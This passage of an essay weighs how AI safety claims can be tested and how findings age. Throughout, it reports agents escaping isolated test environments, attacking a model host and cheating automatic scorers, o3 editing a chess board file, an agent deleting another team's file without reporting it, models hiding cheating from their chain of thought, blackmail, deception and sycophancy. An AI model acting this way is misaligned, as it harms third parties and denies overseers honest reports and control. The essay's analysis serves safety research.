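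By Meehl's standard, McCoy and colleagues were justified in keeping their theory when the effects it predicted shrank in o1-preview, because their risky prediction about GPT-4 and ciphers had come true. Someone who had predicted only that the next model would make mistakes would have had almost no such justification. A successful prediction also supports only the claim it tested. Being right about ciphers doesn't justify a skeptic's promise that an agent can't plan a break-in, and an accurate scaling law is no evidence that larger models will behave well.

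Mayo treats being well tested and being probable as different goals, and alignment researchers need both. They can use odds to choose what to work on, but they should rely on severe tests when they assure others that a system is safe.

### Which safety judgements depend on the dispute?

The harm a system causes depends on what it does, whichever theory of its workings is right. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to keep them offline and isolated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, recounts that they escaped, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whether the agents recombined accounts of break-ins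 from their training text, as a skeptic might say, or reasoned their way out, as an optimist might say.

The dispute matters for judgements about untested situations, such as how far a failure will spread. If models only match patterns, a model that learned to cheat on coding tests should cheat on similar tests and do little else wrong. If models acquire general abilities and something like general aims, the habit could turn up anywhere. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. A skeptic can answer that cheats in human writing are often liars too, so a text predictor would learn the connection. That may be true, but then the pattern-matching view no longer gives a reason to expect failures to stay local. Researchers on both sides should therefore plan for learned misbehaviour to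 spread.

Researchers also have to judge how far good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. Skeptics expect this to depend on wording, and the experiments with reworded problems support them, though less strongly for recent models. Optimists expect a model that has understood a rule to follow it under any wording, but a model that capable is also more likely to recognize a test, so its good behaviour there may not carry over either. The record supports trusting a good result only under the conditions tested. In November 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan held a public competition in which people tried to break 24 models' safeguards. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 500 would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

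Tests on models' internal states had already shown that a chain of thought can be a poor record of the computation behind an answer. AISI's findings from July 2026 bear more directly on oversight. When models tried to cheat, they often wrote nothing about it in their chain of thought. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

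A chain of thought is much stronger evidence when it contains a confession than when it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cheats in 10 percent of runs, mentions it in 40 percent of those, and writes something equally suspicious in 1 percent of honest runs. A suspicious passage raises the probability of cheating from 10 to 82 percent, while the absence of one lowers it only to about 6 percent. Reading the text is worthwhile, but overseers also have to watch what the agent does.

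The last of these judgements is how soon dangerous abilities will arrive. Recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious about tasks that a program can score, and there is much less evidence of rapid progress on tasks that need judgement. This uneven progress should worry alignment researchers more than even progress would. A program can check whether an agent has broken into a computer and can score much of the work of making models more capable, but it can't easily check whether a safety argument is sound. If skeptics are right that gains depend on checkable answers, AI will speed up the creation of dangerous abilities before it speeds up research on controlling them. A safety plan that relies on AI to do the alignment research will work only if the optimists are right about general ability, and the plan should state that assumption.

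### Are claims about AI risk falsifiable?

Safety researchers' own claims have to meet the same criteria. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs with AI, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the best-known of these claims do not. They criticize the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once it is more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

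Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory implies about existing models. If it makes no testable predictions about them, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence, which would be unreasonable.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix. Their list includes Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They say this looks like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and not like what one would expect if making AI nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviors, so the list fits "human drives" better.

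Each side has compared its view with a convenient rival. The cases support Yudkowsky and Soares over the view that niceness is easy, but give them little support over the view that models copy human vices. However, "human drives" can also explain almost any behaviour, because people have done nearly everything. Barnett and colleagues could test their theory by listing human motives now and having outside judges decide, for each of the next fifty serious incidents, whether any motive on the list explains what the model did. Yudkowsky and Soares could say how many incidents they expect the list to leave unexplained.

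The essay also argues from everyday experience that millions of people use these systems daily and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained the models to seem friendly, so their friendliness is little evidence about their goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison depends on prior probability. We trust the colleague because we know how seldom people poison each other, and we have no comparable record for machines more capable than us. If hidden hostility and real friendliness would both produce friendly behaviour in a weak system, that behaviour is little evidence for either.

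The most important practical disagreement is over trial and error. Barnett and colleagues think AI will become powerful gradually, as a company might, so developers can find and correct problems along the way. Critics of the essay reply that even if developers learn to align weak models, there will still be a first model strong enough that a failure can't be undone. Researchers can test part of this now. Trial and error looks better if a correction made to one generation still works in the next, more capable one, in situations nobody trained it for, and worse if the misbehaviour keeps returning in new forms.

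Some defenders of the risk case hold that falsifiability is a relation between two views. If both predict the same events until the catastrophe, neither can be tested against the other, and the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to both. Their opponents answer that a theory compatible with every result is empty, whatever its rivals predict. Bayes's rule accommodates both points, since the Bayes factor compares two views, but a view that spreads its probability over every outcome can't gain much against any rival. The essay by Barnett and colleagues also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. Theoretical arguments can indeed give someone a reason to start with worrying odds, but they can't justify near certainty when other careful people find the same arguments weak.

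A claim can be true even if nobody can check it in time. If the first decisive test of a safety theory would be a disaster, researchers should look for implications of the theory that they can test earlier, and be less confident in it while they have none.

### Predictions that came before the evidence

Alignment researchers have made at least one important prediction that passes the test. In 2016, when agents mostly played games, Dario Amodei and five co-authors warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that agents would find ways to earn their reward without doing the intended task. They expected this "reward hacking" to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, whereas someone who attributed it to a poor grasp of instructions should have expected it to fade.

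In 2025 the research group Palisade told reasoning models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. In the final figures, given in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 percent of 123 runs. The later o3 tried to in 88 percent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An unwinnable game gives a model a strong incentive to cheat, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would cheat in ordinary work.

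AISI found attempted cheating in all five models whose cybersecurity tests it analysed in 2026. One of them, GPT-5.4, cheated 14.1 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Gray Swan's test, published in December, covers more everyday tasks, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one of them, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. These are some of the rates:

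| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), but chance can't explain a range from under 1 to over 60 percent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

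These results confirm the prediction that capable agents would cheat, but not that cheating increases with ability. Some of the most capable models cheated least, and AISI found no clear trend. The US standards agency NIST makes a more careful claim, that cheating may become a larger threat to tests if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat. That could happen even while the rate of cheating falls. An agent that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and completes 10,000 tasks a day would cheat about 80 times a day, and its attempts might be harder to notice.

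The table gives some support to Barnett and colleagues, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Opus 5 did, as one would expect if developers can correct such faults by trial and error. But they also described the bad behaviours on Yudkowsky and Soares's list as rare, which was wrong for cheating by agents. OpenAI was less optimistic in September 2026, when it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026).

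### How findings about deception and flattery age

Safety findings go out of date, as many of those that Queen and Zou retested have. How quickly depends on the kind of claim. A measured rate of deception may not hold for the next release, but a demonstration that a model deceived people remains true of that model and shows that such deception is possible.

Models do still deceive people. In August 2026 Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reported on safety tests in which Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to urge a human developer to add it to a project, and then lied by calling this an innocent mistake. The testers had told the model to attack, so its hostility is unsurprising, but Anthropic's own rules say that Claude should basically never lie to or deceive people.

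Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, has also lasted. Gray Swan measured a rate of 17.0 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November. Still, conclusions drawn from older studies of sycophancy can be too broad. Kelley's *Study*, a University of Arizona news release, describes an experiment on how seven models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, responded to pressure and misinformation in long conversations. It says the experiment reveals "intrinsic limitations". Such an experiment can show that those seven models gave in, but showing that this is intrinsic to language models would require testing many later models trained in different ways.

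Some results last longer because they are partly about people. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes an Oxford study in which AI often gave users wrong health advice, and notes that the study covered only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now out of date. But the errors came mostly from how users asked their questions, and the users stay the same when the model is replaced. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes a ranking of models, which one new release can overturn, from a finding about students' trust or a hospital's routines, which may stay useful for much longer.

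Reassuring findings also go out of date, and relying on an outdated one is more dangerous than guarding against a weakness that models no longer have, which wastes some effort. If a 2024 study found that models could not hide their intentions from a monitor, a safety team that still depends on it in 2026 may be unprotected. It makes sense to retest the reassuring results first.

### Changes in practice

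The easiest improvement is to name the models and the date. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* cites a paper reporting that "Large language models achieve 68%", which turns one result into a claim about every model, including those that don't exist yet. A more specific claim, such as "In March 2026 these three models, with these settings, scored 68 percent", will still be true in ten years. The date matters because published comparisons often use older models. *When Technology Outruns Science* found that 69 percent of the comparisons published in 2026 had tested models at least a year old, up from 16 percent in 2023. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers also justify their choice of models and list what might undermine their conclusions.

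A general claim needs evidence from more than one developer's models. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, sees little point in ranking systems that will be obsolete by the time anyone reads the paper, but thinks looking for behaviour they all share is well worthwhile. By that standard, the finding that agents sometimes cheat is better supported than any single rate in Gray Swan's table.

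Researchers should write down what would refute a claim and register predictions with probabilities before they see the results. An alignment team that thinks it has trained a model to stop cheating might predict with 90 percent confidence that the next version will cheat in under 2 percent of runs on scenarios it has never seen, and say that a rate above 5 percent would show that the training had failed. Journals and conferences can help by asking for these predictions and refutation criteria. In *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, de Wynter (2024) found a rise in claims, unsupported by any human evaluation, that models reason, but also that conference checklists curb some bad research habits.

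The original researchers can make retesting easier by publishing the test's code, keeping some of the questions secret, preparing harder versions for later models, and including an open model that anyone can run years later. The open model helps because companies withdraw their own models, sometimes before the studies that used them appear in print, as *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) documents.

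Opponents should design some tests together, because each is good at anticipating how the other might explain away a result. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as explaining that "no single research team" can explore every useful idea for an evaluation. But the two companies, though commercial rivals, largely agree about what models are. A more informative pairing would be Barnett with Soares, on whether corrections survive from one generation to the next, or Kambhampati with Bubeck, on whether an agent's misbehaviour follows the wording of a task or its purpose. Before the test, both opponents would sign a statement of what each result would mean.

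Where the two positions still disagree, a safety team can often plan for both. Suppose optimists put the chance of a serious accident at 10 percent and skeptics put it at 1 percent. Someone who finds the two views equally likely should put the risk at 5.5 percent. Evidence that shifts the odds eightfold towards the optimists would raise it to 9 percent. A precaution that prevents the accident and costs 3 percent of the damage is worth buying at either level of risk. The evidence would change the decision only for precautions that cost between 5.5 and 9 percent of the damage.

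Many precautions take little enough effort to fall below that range, such as limiting an agent's permissions, logging its actions as well as its chain of thought, and having people check work that no program can. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage because AISI's engineers had built those systems securely, which didn't require them to settle whether the model could reason.
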